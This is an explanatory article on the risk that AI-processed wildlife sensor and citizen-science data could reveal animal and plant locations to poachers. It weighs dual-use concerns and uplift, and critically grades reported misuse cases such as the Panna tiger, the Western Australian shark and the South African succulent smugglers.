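# AI Ecological Sensing and the Risk of Aiding Wildlife Poaching

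## What is ecological sensing, and why do locations matter to poachers?

Ecological sensing means recording wildlife with devices such as animal tags, cameras, microphones, drones and satellites. Ecologists use the records to estimate how many animals there are, where they go and whether they are disappearing. AI now does much of the sorting because the devices produce far more pictures and sound than people can go through. Almost every record also includes a place and time. Poaching, the illegal killing, capture or collection of wild animals or plants, depends on knowing where and when to find them.

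The volumes are large. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, put the holdings of Wildlife Insights, an online platform where research groups pool their pictures, at about 200 million images with human-checked labels. Both work at Google, whose open model SpeciesNet can sort about 30,000 pictures a day on an ordinary laptop. In Yellowstone National Park in the United States, fifty sound recorders gather roughly 500,000 hours of audio a year for computer models to search for wolves, according to Mongabay's *What 500,000 hours of Yellowstone sound can tell us about wolves* (2026). (Fifty machines running without a break would log about 438,000 hours, so the figure is a generous round one.)

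In 2024 a panel of 27 conservation scientists and AI specialists looked at what AI could do for conservation. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, by Reynolds, Beery and colleagues on the panel, is mostly hopeful, but it also warns that wider use of drones, sound recorders, camera traps and tags brings a risk of misuse.

### The sensors and what each one reveals

Telemetry follows an animal through a tag that transmits a signal. Cooke, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Biologging and biotelemetry tools bridge behaviour and physiology*, distinguish it from biologging, in which the device stores its data until someone retrieves it, though some tags do both. A person with a receiver can detect a radio tag from hundreds or thousands of metres away. Acoustic tags use sound to do the same under water. A GPS tag calculates its own position and can send it by satellite or mobile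 network to an online account. Geographical's *The free technology platform transforming conservation worldwide* (2026) describes one such tag, a collar on an elephant matriarch in northern Kenya. The collar is part of the technology behind EarthRanger, a free platform for monitoring wildlife.

Some tags' signals are easier to intercept than others. *A Novel Framework to Protect Animal Data in a World of Ecosurveillance* (Lennox, Harcourt and colleagues, 2020) rates radio and acoustic tags as highly vulnerable because receivers are affordable and the signals are often unencrypted. It rates satellite tags as low risk because their transmissions are hard to intercept and the positions are usually password-protected. Anyone can see the positions from any type of tag once they are in an open database or on a published map.

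A camera trap stays in one place. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) explains that movement in front of the lens triggers a burst of pictures, in infrared at night, and that the camera often records the time and temperature too. Each picture shows that a species was at a particular place and time. After a few months, the pictures also show habits, because an animal that uses the same path tends to pass at similar hours.

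Sound recorders detect animals that never walk in front of a camera, but they give a less precise location. The recorder's own position is exact, while a wolf it records could have been anywhere within earshot, and howls carry a long way. Drones can survey an area without anyone having to walk it, and they often carry thermal cameras. Lahoz-Monfort and Magrath (2021) explain in *A Comprehensive Overview of Technologies for Species and Habitat Monitoring and Conservation* that thermal cameras can show animals in the dark because animals give off infrared radiation at their normal body temperature, though the images have far lower resolution than those from ordinary cameras.

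Members of the public also record wildlife with their phones and submit sightings to citizen-science platforms such as iNaturalist or eBird. Each sighting becomes an occurrence record, which states that a species was present at a given place and time. The workshop report *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026) includes a scenario in which volunteers in Wyoming log wildlife on iNaturalist. The public map engages the community, but its precise locations could also help poachers.

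### From the trigger to the ranger's inbox

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a working system, Trap Tracker RT, in enough detail to follow a single picture through it. Trap Tracker RT is software that a conservation group runs on its own computer. Suppose a giant pangolin, a scaly anteater, walks past one of the group's cameras at night.

The camera takes a picture and uploads it over the mobile network, either by email or straight to the group's computer. The software files it in a folder for that camera. The group knows where each camera stands, so it can tell where the picture was taken even if the file contains no coordinates.

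The computer then runs MegaDetector, a model that finds animals, people and vehicles in camera-trap pictures but does not identify species. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes MegaDetector and SpeciesNet as the two most prominent open tools in the field. MegaDetector draws a box around the pangolin, and a second model, a species classifier, names the animal in the box and gives a confidence score. The classifier that Fergus tested covers 33 kinds of animal from sub-Saharan Africa. The computer saves the original picture, a marked-up copy and a database entry. If the species is on the group's watch-list and the score reaches the threshold (0.50 by default), the software emails both pictures to everyone on the alert list. In bench tests, the alert went out about six seconds after the upload finished.

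The pangolin's location is now stored in a database on one computer and in every recipient's inbox. If the picture came in by email, the mail provider has handled it too. Conservation AI, an earlier platform from the same research group that has since closed, also sent every picture to servers in the United Kingdom. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Wildlife Conservation* (Fergus, Chalmers and colleagues, 2024) reported that the platform was handling more than 1.5 million images a week and keeping the results in an online database. A group can set up Trap Tracker RT so that no picture leaves the site before the alert does, though this takes more work to install and secure. The extra work is worthwhile because a stream of time-stamped rhinoceros or pangolin pictures from known cameras is, in Fergus's words, "a live map of where those animals are".

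Most camera-trap projects work more slowly. The camera saves images to a memory card, someone collects the card weeks or months later, and models process the images in a batch. The images may end up in a shared archive such as Wildlife Insights, which stores them with information about each camera's deployment. A project can embargo both.

A memory card with tens of thousands of unsorted frames, many showing only grass, would be of little use to a thief, but once AI models label the frames, the card becomes a searchable list of species, cameras and times. Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports that full automation cut the analysis from months, or even a year, to days, with nearly the same scientific conclusions. Anyone who obtained the pictures could save the same time. The number of photographs also matters. A post about a 2018 conference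 talk on the computer-security blog Light Blue Touchpaper argued that a single geotagged photograph may be harmless, while a collection of thousands shows a poacher where to go.

### Finding, reaching, taking and selling

A poacher has to find the target, reach it, take it and sell it. Criminologists break this process into more detailed steps, which they list in a "crime script". The script for rhino poaching in *Understanding site selection of illegal border crossings into a fenced protected area* has seven stages. For tigers in the Russian Far East, *Using crime script analysis to elucidate the details of Amur tiger poaching* places learning the animals' movements in the preparation stage, along with recruiting accomplices and getting a vehicle and a firearm. Some poachers have a buyer before they start preparing, and sometimes a buyer with an order seeks out a poacher.

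Wildlife data mainly helps poachers find animals. Coordinates may also suggest how to approach a place, but they don't get a poacher past a patrol or provide a rifle or a buyer. Lennox and colleagues point out that even a rare animal may live where poachers cannot reach it. A record is most useful to a poacher who has everything else in place and only needs to know where to find an animal.

How much a location helps a poacher depends on the species. A rhinoceros poacher also needs a weapon and contacts who can move the horn. A small reptile or an orchid fits in a bag, so if anyone can walk to the site and collectors already want the species, the main difficulty is finding it.

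### What makes a record useful to a poacher

How useful a location record is to a poacher depends largely on how exact it is, how recent it is, and whether the target stays put, a trait that ecologists call site fidelity. If a record is accurate to within a distance *r*, and the target could have moved a distance *d* since, a poacher has to search a circle of area π(*r* + *d*)². For a target that has not moved, an *r* of 10 metres gives a circle of about 314 square metres, slightly more than a tennis court. An *r* of 10 kilometres gives 314 square kilometres, a million times as much. An exact record soon becomes less useful if the target moves. If an animal could have gone 5 kilometres since a 10-metre fix, the search area grows to about 79 square kilometres.

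Lennox and colleagues divide tracking data into three categories by how recent it is. Real-time data shows where an animal is now. Near real-time data, such as the log of a receiver that the animal swam past, gives its last known position, usually to within 100 metres. Archived data shows its general pattern of movement. They judge the danger to be greatest in the field, where somebody might intercept a live signal.

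A tiger ranges widely, so *d* grows by the hour. A live signal from its collar would be very useful to a poacher, but a single fix from last month would be of little use. A long archive of positions can stay useful because animals return to places they like. Teixeira, van der Westhuizen and Shrader released the elephant positions from *Despite Potential Risks African Elephants Do Not Always Avoid Mountaineering* only on request, saying that distributing the data "exposes their preferred locations to poachers".

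A gecko that lives in one cave system stays within it, so a ten-year-old record is almost as useful to a poacher as yesterday's, provided the animals are still there. Even a vague record may be enough. If a circle 20 kilometres across contains only one suitable cave, a poacher who has the circle and a description of the habitat can find the cave. Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017), in *Do not publish*, therefore ask biologists to reconsider publishing habitat descriptions as well as coordinates. One of their examples is a Chinese cave-dwelling gecko with a high market price. Since 1999, poachers have wiped it out at the place where scientists first found it, according to IFLScience's *Poachers are using scientific papers to locate endangered species whereabouts*.

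Collectors also target plants, and the conservation biologist Mark Burgman named orchids among the groups under acute pressure in Serpent Research's *Call to keep secrets on rare species draws reluctant support* (2017). A rooted plant's *d* is zero for as long as it lives, so an old record is nearly as useful as a new one unless the plant has died or someone has dug it up. Withholding the record for a year or two therefore doesn't protect the plant, but making the published location less precise does. For a single fix on a tiger, a delay of a few weeks provides most of the protection.

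### Dual use and uplift

Research is dual-use when its findings can be used for both good and harm. The term is often applied to research on dangerous pathogens, where a paper on what makes a microbe more virulent might help doctors or a bioterrorist. Lindenmayer and Scheele applied it to rare species, because information that scientists publish to aid conservation can also help people commit illegal acts against those species. They wrote that poachers had gone after more than 20 reptile species soon after scientists first described them. They also worried about trespass and about disturbance by photographers.

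They advise sharing less about a species' location as the risk rises. For a species that sells for a high price, withholding the location may be the only option. They would publish a broad area when the risk is moderate and everything when it is low. They also think ecologists have an easier problem than virologists, because a paper on a rare species can usually leave out the coordinates and still be sound, repeatable science. That seems right for the description of a new gecko, but it is less convincing for a study of where a species lives, because the locations are the result.

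Dual use establishes only that harm is possible. Its size is a matter of uplift, meaning what a tool or dataset adds to what a poacher could already do without it. In principle it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the data) − P(success without it)

How much location data helps a poacher depends on what the poacher already knows. The exact, live position of an elephant herd that a whole village walks past every morning tells a local poacher almost nothing new. The coordinates of a gecko that only a handful of biologists have ever seen could raise a collector's chances of finding it from near zero to good. The same dataset can therefore help a villager, a corrupt guard and a dealer on another continent by different amounts.

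Uplift also has to be assessed separately for each part of an AI system. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) concedes that its species-recognition model could make protected species easier for poachers to identify, but says the primary risk comes from precise locations, and its data has no geotags. This is the developers' assessment of their own model. Light Blue Touchpaper was more concerned about recognition and suggested that tools for telling individual animals apart could make poaching even easier.

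In 2020, Lennox and colleagues knew of only a few reported cases of misuse of tracking tags and expected relatively few projects to need special security. Steven Cooke, who helped write that assessment, and other colleagues advised in 2026 that it may be best not to do a study at all if malicious use of its data is highly likely.

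## Which cases show wildlife data being used against wildlife?

People have used published locations to find and take rare plants, and probably reptiles too. The evidence about tracking tags is weaker. *Troubling issues at the frontier of animal tracking for conservation and management* (Cooke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes five incidents in which someone sought tag data, or seemed to be using it, for a purpose the researchers never intended. No account of these incidents establishes that a poacher took an animal.

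Several of the best-known cases involve photographers, anglers, hunters and, in Western Australia, a government department, rather than poachers. The table grades each case by its outcome (taken, attempted, disturbed or only suspected) and by the best source for it. The outcome can be certain even when the link to data is not. For example, it may be clear that a smuggler took plants but not how he found them. The last column gives the main weakness of each case.

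| Case | Outcome | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panna tiger's collar data, India, 2013 | Attempted at most | The targeted researcher, through the press | Nobody knows who tried to log in, or why |
| Tagged white shark, Western Australia, 2014 | Attempted, in an official cull | Official statements | Later papers report a killing that these statements do not |
| Radio-tagged animals, Banff, Canada, 2016 | Suspected disturbance | Official order and park staff | Staff had charged nobody |
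| Northern pike, Minnesota, around 2001 | Attempted, by petition | Researchers, citing a fishing magazine | The anglers never got the data |
| Collared wolves, Yellowstone | Suspected | Press | Nobody has caught a hunter following a signal |
| Wild pigs, United States | Taken alive and moved | Researchers' testimony | No dates or numbers |
| Cave gecko *Goniurosaurus luii*, China, 1999 | Taken | Researchers' testimony, disputed | Trade began before publication |
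| Warty newt, Laos, after 2002 | Taken | Researcher's testimony | Collectors also hired local people |
| Two cave geckos, China | Taken | Researcher's testimony | Depends on one scientist's statement |
| More than 20 new reptile species | Taken | Researchers' testimony | No list of the species |
| Rare parrot, Australia | Taken | Researcher's testimony, second-hand | No date, court or species |
| Succulents, South Africa, 2015 | Taken | Press reports of a seizure | Unclear which source led to which plants |
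| Slipper orchid, Vietnam, 2010 | Taken | Press | Three kinds of publicity came together |
| "Living rock" cactus, Mexico, by 2002 | Taken | Enthusiast's testimony | The published location was vague |
| Pink-tailed worm-lizard, Australia | Disturbed | Researchers' testimony | No confirmed theft of a lizard |
| Nesting painted snipe | Disturbed | Birding website | A single report |

### Tracking tags

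In July 2013 Krishnamurthy Ramesh, who headed the monitoring programme at Panna Tiger Reserve in central India, received a warning that someone had tried to get into his work email. Ingber (2013), in *"Cyberpoaching" Feared as New Threat to Rare Wildlife*, reported that the attempt came from a city more than 1,000 kilometres from Ramesh's office and that the mail server blocked it. The inbox held the location of a young male tiger whose collar had been sending GPS positions, hourly at first and later every four hours. The file was encrypted, and reading it required the manufacturer's conversion software and details of that collar. Ramesh said an intruder would have seen only "unusual numbers or symbols".

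The collar's battery had also run out at about that time. Even if the file had been readable, it would have shown only where the tiger had been. The state forest department opened an inquiry with the police, but nobody knew at the time whether the person was a poacher or had made a mistake. Staff later saw the tiger several times, and a team stayed within 500 metres of it to deter poachers.

Later accounts overstated the incident. A passage from the magazine Yale Environment 360, reproduced in beSpacific's *Species at risk as poachers exploit online research data*, describes hackers "apparently successfully" getting into the data. Cooke and colleagues reported the outcome correctly but called the incident "cyber poaching", which assumes a motive that nobody had established. A blocked login by an unknown person is a good reason to protect an email account but very weak evidence that poachers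 hack collars.

The Western Australian case is much better documented. Researchers had fitted white sharks with acoustic tags to study their movements, and detections from receivers near popular beaches were used to warn swimmers. On 19 December 2014 the state's Department of Fisheries announced that it would set gear to catch one tagged shark, according to *Shark threat at Warnbro Sound prompts action* (2014) on SharkSmart, the state's shark-warning website. The department had detected the shark within a kilometre of the shore on consecutive days, just before the school holidays. Crews set baited lines and would have shot the shark if they had caught it alive, RNZ's *Hunt for great white continues* (2014) reported the next day.

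The department withdrew the order three days after the announcement because detections had fallen (SharkSmart, *Shark capture order rescinded*, 2014). That statement mentions no catch, and the surfing magazine The Inertia reported that the shark had escaped to deeper water. Yet Cooke and colleagues wrote that the data "were then used to locate and kill tagged animals", and *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits* (Tulloch, Auerbach and colleagues, 2018) also describes the agency as using research data to kill sharks. Both papers cite the same 2015 article, and neither identifies a shark that died. The statements from the time support describing the Warnbro Sound case as an attempt to kill the shark.

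Another allegation concerns how the department justified the order. The shark conservationist Blair Ranford pointed out that detections on the public website had fallen from 14 and 16 a day early that week to six, nine and nine just before the hunt. A department spokeswoman replied that its own count included detections from a mobile receiver. *The Murky Waters Where Science Becomes a Tool for Killing* (Ranford, 2015), published by the campaign group Sea Shepherd, concludes that officers followed the shark by its tag and then counted the resulting detections as evidence of danger. The spokeswoman confirmed the mobile receiver, but Ranford inferred that officers used it to build a case against the shark.

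According to Cooke and colleagues, the agency had the tagging data because its own research permits required scientists to supply it. Encryption and passwords can't stop a lawful recipient from later using the data for another purpose. The Inertia reported that some of the scientists who had tagged sharks elsewhere in Australia considered withholding their data from the state, which would have weakened the warning system for swimmers.

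Staff at Banff National Park in the Canadian Rockies came to suspect that photographers were finding bears and wolves by listening for the VHF radio signals from their collars, which raised concerns about disturbance to the animals. Parks Canada's *Restricted activity order* (2016) bans using or possessing a VHF receiver to follow tagged wildlife in Banff and two neighbouring parks. The maximum penalty is $25,000.

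Cooke and colleagues state as fact that photographers had tracked the animals, but the park's own staff were more careful. PetaPixel's *Canadian Parks Ban Radio Receivers, Blame Overzealous Photographers* (2016) quotes Bill Hunt, a resource conservation manager, on "a few incidents where we've suspected" people of using scanners in their vehicles, "presumably after photos". A park ecologist told the local newspaper Rocky Mountain Outlook that nobody had been charged. Photographers could still harm the animals without meaning to. Cooke and colleagues note that frequent visitors can make a wild animal used to people, and that it may have to be put down if it then comes into conflict with them.

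The Minnesota anglers took a legal route, petitioning for the movement data of tagged northern pike so that they could catch more fish. They argued that the public should have the data because it had paid for the study, but they lost. Cooke and colleagues, who take the case from a 2001 article in the magazine *In-Fisherman*, treat it as a sign of what some people believe they are entitled to. This is the only one of the five cases in which the people who wanted the data said so and gave their reasons.

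Hunters are suspected of singling out collared wolves that leave Yellowstone. Cooke and colleagues attribute this suspicion to media speculation, though they add that some anti-wolf groups' websites offered advice on working out tag codes. Yale Environment 360, as reproduced by beSpacific, reported that hunters had shared tips on using the collar signals and that many collared wolves had died outside the park, but that no hunter had been caught tracking one. Those deaths would be evidence that hunters used the signals only if collared wolves that left the park died at a higher rate than uncollared wolves that left, and neither account compares the two rates.

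Cooke and colleagues also describe abuses they anticipated but had not observed, such as members of the public fitting their own tags to animals or saboteurs releasing duplicate tag codes to corrupt a study. Lennox and colleagues label the examples in their table of misuse as hypothetical. Readers can easily mistake such lists for records of real incidents, which are far fewer.

### Newly described reptiles and amphibians

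The warning about published locations goes back to a letter in *Science*, *Scientific description can imperil species* (Stuart, Rhodin and colleagues, 2006). It described three Asian species that came under threat after scientists named them: the gecko *Goniurosaurus luii*, an Indonesian turtle and a newt from Laos. Live Science's *For Rare-Species Poachers, Scientific Journals Are Treasure Maps* quotes the letter as saying that scientific papers had become "a treasure map for commercial collectors".

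The gecko became the standard example. L. Lee Grismer, who described it in 1999 and co-signed the letter, said that the animals "hit the pet trade with a bang" within months and sold for $1,500 each. *Endangered by Research* (Guterman, 2006) reports that he had not gone back to the site, but other scientists told him it looked as if a bomb had hit it, with the rocks smashed and no geckos anywhere.

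Lukáš Kratochvíl, an ecologist at Charles University in Prague, disputed the order of events. He replied in *Science* that people had already been hunting the gecko heavily for the pet trade and local medicine, and that it had probably disappeared from its discovery site before the description was published. He had strong evidence that the trade came first. Japanese geneticists had studied specimens from pet dealers before the species had a name, and the man who collected the specimen used for the description had learned of the gecko from commercial collectors.

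In *Response*, Stuart and Grismer (2006), who had both signed the letter, conceded that the gecko was harvested before it was described, but they kept a narrower claim. They wrote that right after the description, its price in the United States rose from about $500 under an older name to about $1,500 under the new one, because hobbyists wanted something unique. The description probably didn't show collectors where to go, but it may have given them more reason to go by tripling the price. Leaving out the coordinates would not have prevented that increase. Hobbyists later bred the gecko so successfully that captive-born young sold for about $40, and demand for wild ones fell.

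Later accounts, including Lindenmayer and Scheele's essay, mostly leave out this exchange. Press articles have repeated the simple version, in which poachers read the paper and emptied the site.

The Laotian newt is a better example of a paper guiding collectors to a species. Bryan Stuart described the newt in 2002, later found it for sale online, and learned that German and Japanese collectors had hired local people to gather it. Stuart told Guterman that the original description contained everything anyone had published about the species, so a foreign dealer had few other sources of information. The dealers still depended on residents who knew the area. Stuart could not say how much harm they had done because nobody knew how many newts there had been.

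A scientist named Yang gave Live Science a similar account of two cave geckos. Soon after the papers appeared, Yang said, collectors began taking the geckos for sale "using the location information in my papers", and both species ended up in the American and European pet trade. A photograph caption in Toropov (2021) reports that a Chinese cave gecko described in 2013 also appeared for sale online soon afterward. Collectors may have read the paper, but the quick sale is also consistent with dealers already having the animals and using the new name only to advertise them, as happened with *G. luii*.

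That ambiguity also affects the largest number in the literature, Lindenmayer and Scheele's figure of more than 20 newly described reptiles. They name only one of the species, *G. luii*. Without a full list and the dates of first sale, nobody can tell how many were already in trade when their descriptions appeared. The figure may be an accurate count of new species that soon had a market, but it can't be used as a count of species that poachers found through scientific papers.

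In two reported cases, wildlife smugglers had scientific papers with them or in their shipments. Brazilian officials caught smugglers carrying copies of papers by the tarantula specialist Rogerio Bertani, according to Guterman. Lindenmayer described a seizure of one of Australia's rarest parrots, which poachers were shipping abroad in an industrial cooler along with scientific papers that gave the bird's location. Mental Floss' *Should Scientists Battle Poachers by Keeping Animal Locations Secret?* reports his account without a date, a court or the name of the species. Papers found with a smuggler are good evidence that the smuggler was interested in the research, and in the parrot case that interest apparently included the bird's location. However, both accounts come from a scientist or a reporter, and a customs or court document would be stronger evidence.

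### Plants

One persuasive case comes from South Africa, where authorities searched a travelling couple's guest room in 2015 and found more than 2,200 succulents worth around $100,000, according to High Country News. Hundreds of the plants belonged to threatened species. The couple reportedly ran a website that sold poached succulents.

According to the business news site Trellis, they had also brought electronic journal articles describing new species, extracts from books and data lists on threatened plants, messages from botanical mailing lists, and pages from JSTOR Global Plants, a digital archive of museum specimens. They also had photographs and information from the citizen-science platform iSpot, maps from off-road driving websites, and hundreds of GPS waypoints for rare plants, apparently downloaded from the internet.

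Here the plants, the maps and the people were all in one place, and that rules out most of the innocent explanations that trouble the other cases. The couple had clearly used online sources to plan the trip. Trellis suggests that the same knowledge would once have taken dozens of long field trips and "an entire botanical career, perhaps". If that is even roughly right, the uplift was large. It is harder to say which of the sources mattered. A museum label, an iSpot photograph and a driving map each contribute something different, and a gap in one could often be filled from another. (The reports are not all independent, either: both High Country News and Tulloch and colleagues rely on Yale Environment 360.)

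Vietnam's slipper orchid *Paphiopedilum canhii* declined faster. Commercial collectors removed 99 percent of the plants shortly after the species was discovered, National Geographic (2019) reported, prompted by a picture on the internet, an article in a trade magazine and the formal description in a journal. Because all three played a part, censoring the journal might not have stopped the collectors. National Geographic also reported that an orchid from Borneo was on sale before its discoverers had described it. They published anyway, and wrote that the description would raise the plant's commercial value and endanger it further.

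Guterman also describes a slipper orchid for which hiding the location would not have been enough, because traders knew about the plant before scientists did. A dealer found the spectacular new orchid in Peru and smuggled it into the United States, where botanists first saw it. Within a year, an orchid expert visiting the region in Peru found four sites stripped bare and seven large sacks stuffed with plants at another.

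The other was a "living rock" cactus from Mexico that looks like the stones around it. The scientists who described it in 1992 gave only vague details of where it grew, and for about ten years nobody touched it. By 2002 poachers had found the site without published coordinates and removed almost every plant. Scientists discovered two more sites and did not publish them. In 2003 the British cactus enthusiast Geoff Bailey and two companions searched and found no plants. The vague description may have protected the cactus for those ten years, or collectors may have taken that long to become interested.

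Court cases rarely show how offenders found the wildlife they took. Sierra Club's *The Trees Have Eyes* reports that a smuggler received two years in prison in 2022 for trying to export dudleya, a wild succulent, but does not explain how anyone had found the plants. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant had the plants and meant to export them, and can usually do so without showing which website or acquaintance revealed their location.

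### Trespassers, birdwatchers and pig hunters

Lindenmayer and Scheele's research permits required them to upload their records of the pink-tailed worm-lizard, an endangered Australian reptile that looks like a snake, to public government wildlife atlases. Soon afterwards, farmers who had let the two scientists onto their land caught trespassers looking for the lizard. The trespassers damaged the rocky outcrops where it lives. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), the scientists said that the trespassers had "scoured online wildlife atlases".

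The timing fits, and the scientists knew both the farmers and the sites. The trespassers' motives are less certain. Kobilinsky's article for The Wildlife Society describes them as people curious about the species and "likely involved" in the pet trade. Lindenmayer went further in the same article and said that some of the animals his group worked on "were being poached — and only because location records were published". He may be right, but he named no species there and gave no incident that would let anyone check whether publication was the only cause. The worm-lizard case itself is evidence of disturbance and damage to habitat. The researchers also lost goodwill among landowners, whose permission they needed to continue.

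Birdwatchers can use a bird's location in ways that harm it, even if they don't want to own it. Tulloch and colleagues cite a birding website's report that a pair of painted snipe, which are secretive wading birds, abandoned their nest after someone shared its location and enthusiasts came to look.

In another of their examples, some Australian landholders hurriedly cleared rare and threatened plant communities after a government report mapped them, before anyone could protect the vegetation. The plants were on their own land, so the landholders didn't need the map to find them. They acted because they learned from it that the plants mattered to the government.

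McClure, Burdett and colleagues (2018) explain in the data-availability note of *A globally-distributed alien invasive species poses risks to United States imperiled species* why they could not release the map of wild pig populations they had used. Hunters had a history of using the data to find pigs, which they then baited, trapped and moved to stock other places for hunting. This "greatly interfered" with efforts to control and eradicate the animals.

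Two employees of the United States Department of Agriculture, which runs the national programme against wild pigs, helped write the paper, so they were well placed to know. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a technical note, though they gave no dates or numbers. The map was coarse. Wildlife officials had drawn the areas where pigs were established, not the locations of individual animals, but this was enough for hunters who had bait and traps and were after a common animal. The victims were mostly other species. McClure and colleagues estimated that wild pigs already overlapped with 123 of the 141 threatened or endangered animal species that pigs could harm directly.

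### From use to decline

The case of the South African couple shows that poachers have used online data. It is less clear whether publication has made any species decline. Tulloch and colleagues judged much of the evidence "anecdotal", with few direct links between published locations and a later fall in numbers. They looked for direct evidence that sharing data had harmed a population through any of eight kinds of threat, from the pet trade to traditional medicine. They found no published literature making that link for traditional medicine or harvesting for food.

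The six remaining entries are also weaker than the heading "direct evidence" suggests. The shark entry reports killings that the official statements about Warnbro Sound do not confirm. The reptile entry cites Stuart and colleagues' letter, whose best-known example was traded before it was named. The lion entry is about corrupt hunting operators who track known animals, and it mentions no published dataset. The entries on succulents, snipe and land clearing come from websites, and only the succulent entry has physical evidence behind it.

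The search was too narrow to rule out that published data has aided poaching. In August 2017, the team searched Web of Science, a database of academic literature, for papers that combined "species" with phrases such as "data sharing" or "data publication" and with words for poaching or hunting. Such a database mostly excludes court files and customs reports, and a paper about collectors who had read a "type locality" or a "species description" might use none of the data-sharing phrases. Anything published after the search is also missing. "Anecdotal" fairly describes what the search found, but the search probably missed much of the better evidence.

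Measuring the effect properly would take a comparison. Ecologists would count a species at several sites, publish the locations of some, and see whether numbers then fell faster there than at the unpublished sites:

effect of publishing = change at published sites − change at unpublished sites

Few scientists would run that experiment on a species that collectors want. Past publications could serve instead if someone had counted the plants or animals beforehand, but newly discovered species rarely have those counts. Even a good comparison could miss part of the harm. Poachers emptied the Mexican cactus's published site and, it seems, its unpublished ones too. The formula would give an effect close to zero in this case, although news of the species may have sent collectors looking for it everywhere.

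### Why so few cases come to light

Reading an open database is not unusual. Thousands of people read the same page, and investigators can't tell a collector from a student by the download log. A theft at a remote site that scientists visit only once may go unnoticed for years. When someone does find an empty cave or a patch of holes in the ground, there may be no suspect. Even with a suspect, investigators already have the animals or plants and may not ask how he found them. The South African couple were unusual in keeping their research on paper in the same room as the plants.

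According to Yale Environment 360, quoted in the Fish Ecology and Conservation Physiology Laboratory's *Unnatural Surveillance*, there was no proof of a widespread problem with tracking data, but researchers and equipment makers often have an interest in under-reporting abuse. A scientist who reports it might lose a permit or access to land, and a manufacturer might lose customers. Cases can also be exaggerated, because dramatic stories about hackers and tigers spread easily. The account of the Panna incident became more alarming as it spread.

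None of the accounts of these cases mentions AI. Most of the incidents happened before 2018, so they are a poor guide to what collectors do with current models. Using AI could also make collectors harder to detect, because someone who asked a model to gather and summarise the same journal articles and species records would not need to carry printouts. Investigators would have to search a phone or an online account for the evidence.

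The short list of known cases doesn't show how common the problem is, because nobody has measured what share of cases come to light. Suppose there are ten genuine known cases. If half of all cases come to light, the true number is about 20. If one in a thousand does, it is about 10,000. A person who says that the known cases are a tiny fraction of the total is assuming that very few come to light, and a person who says that the problem is rare because few cases are known is assuming that a large share do. Hall (2017), in *Tracking Wildlife for Science Could Actually Help Poachers*, found it hard to say even how often hackers had tried to get at tracking data.

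The same applies to a single species. Suppose a botanist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that collectors have already used her published records, and she has heard of no incident. If only one such case in a hundred becomes known, she should lower her estimate only to about 19.8 percent. If nine in ten become known, she should lower it to about 2.4 percent. She would learn far more by going back to the site and counting the plants.

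## How do poachers find their targets without research data?

Most poachers either know where their target lives or know someone who does. The baseline for measuring uplift is what they can learn in these ways.

### What convicted offenders told interviewers

The most detailed account comes from interviews in South African prisons. Between August 2018 and May 2019, researchers from TRAFFIC, an organisation that monitors the wildlife trade, interviewed 73 people serving sentences for wildlife offences. Fifty-four had taken part in the rhino horn trade. The others had dealt in abalone, a large edible sea snail, or cycads, palm-like plants that wealthy South Africans buy for their gardens.

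*Insights from the incarcerated* (Moneron, Brock and Newton, 2020) reports that the offenders chose places from what they already knew. They considered it "common knowledge" that Kruger National Park had rhinos and that abalone lived along certain coasts. Some did research, including one man who searched the internet for private game reserves with rhinos and another who looked up where cycads grow naturally. Reserves that want tourists advertise their rhinos, so the first man hardly needed a scientific database.

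Poachers who know that Kruger has rhinos still have to search a park the size of Wales. The rhino poachers described going in and looking. They stayed no more than a day because they feared the rangers, and if they had not found a rhino by then, they left and tried again another time. Others relied on park and reserve employees to tell them where the rhinos were. In one case, a stranger asked a worker on a private reserve whether it had rhinos and offered him money to arrange a killing. The worker recruited his cousin, who knew how to hunt.

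Nearly a quarter of the interviews mentioned corruption, including bribed customs officers as well as rangers. The true share may be higher. About 92 percent of the rhino offenders said they had been caught inside the park or reserve. A poacher who knows where the patrols are is less likely to end up in prison, so a prison sample probably includes too few people with good inside information. It would also miss anyone who had used stolen tracking data successfully.

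Cycads are rare, so finding them was a larger part of the job. Nearly half of the cycad offenders said that somebody had hired them "to cut down trees" and that they had not known it was illegal. The person who hired them knew the site and told them which plants to dig up. One offender partnered with a man who had taken cycads before and knew where to find them in four provinces. Offenders also asked farmers, some of whom sold the plants on their land.

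The abalone divers mostly lived close to the reefs. Rival crews warned each other about police boats but did not tell each other which reefs had abalone, which suggests that exact locations were valuable even to people who lived nearby.

### Insiders at Kruger

In 2011 Kruger had about 10,600 white rhinos, or an average of one for every 1.8 square kilometres. By 2020 it had about 2,600, or one for every 7.4, though the remaining rhinos are concentrated in the south. With fewer rhinos, a poacher who walks in and looks is less likely to find one, so a tip from a staff member becomes more valuable.

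For *Landscape of fear*, Rademeyer (2023) interviewed 15 people, including park officials, police and conservation managers. He reported that crime syndicates were approaching staff more often as rhinos became harder to find. Cathy Dreyer, the head ranger, told him that nobody could now come into Kruger "without some sort of inside link or inside information".

Estimates of how many employees help poachers vary widely. Some officials believed that 40 percent of the park's law enforcement staff were involved, and others put it at 70 percent in some areas. These figures are guesses, and the 40 percent includes people suspected of other crimes, such as stealing fuel. Forty percent of the park's roughly 600 enforcement staff would be 240 people, while Mail & Guardian (2023) reported that the park had dismissed 54 employees for involvement in crime since 2012. The firmest evidence is from bank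 records, in which the auditing firm KPMG and the Hawks, a police unit for serious crime, found payments from syndicates to at least 50 staff members, but nobody knows how many of them passed on the locations of rhinos.

In April 2022, police arrested two veteran rangers from one section of the park and accused them of selling tactical information to poachers. For the next 65 days, according to Rademeyer, the park recorded no poaching attempts in that section. This suggests the information had helped poachers, but the arrests may also have frightened off other poachers and their helpers. A better test would compare the section with its neighbours over the same 65 days.

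Some insiders kill animals themselves. In October 2026 a court sentenced a former regional ranger and a former veterinary technician to ten years in prison for killing a white rhino in 2016, according to SAnews' *Two former officials sentenced for the illegal killing of a white rhino* (2026). They had misused a state-issued firearm.

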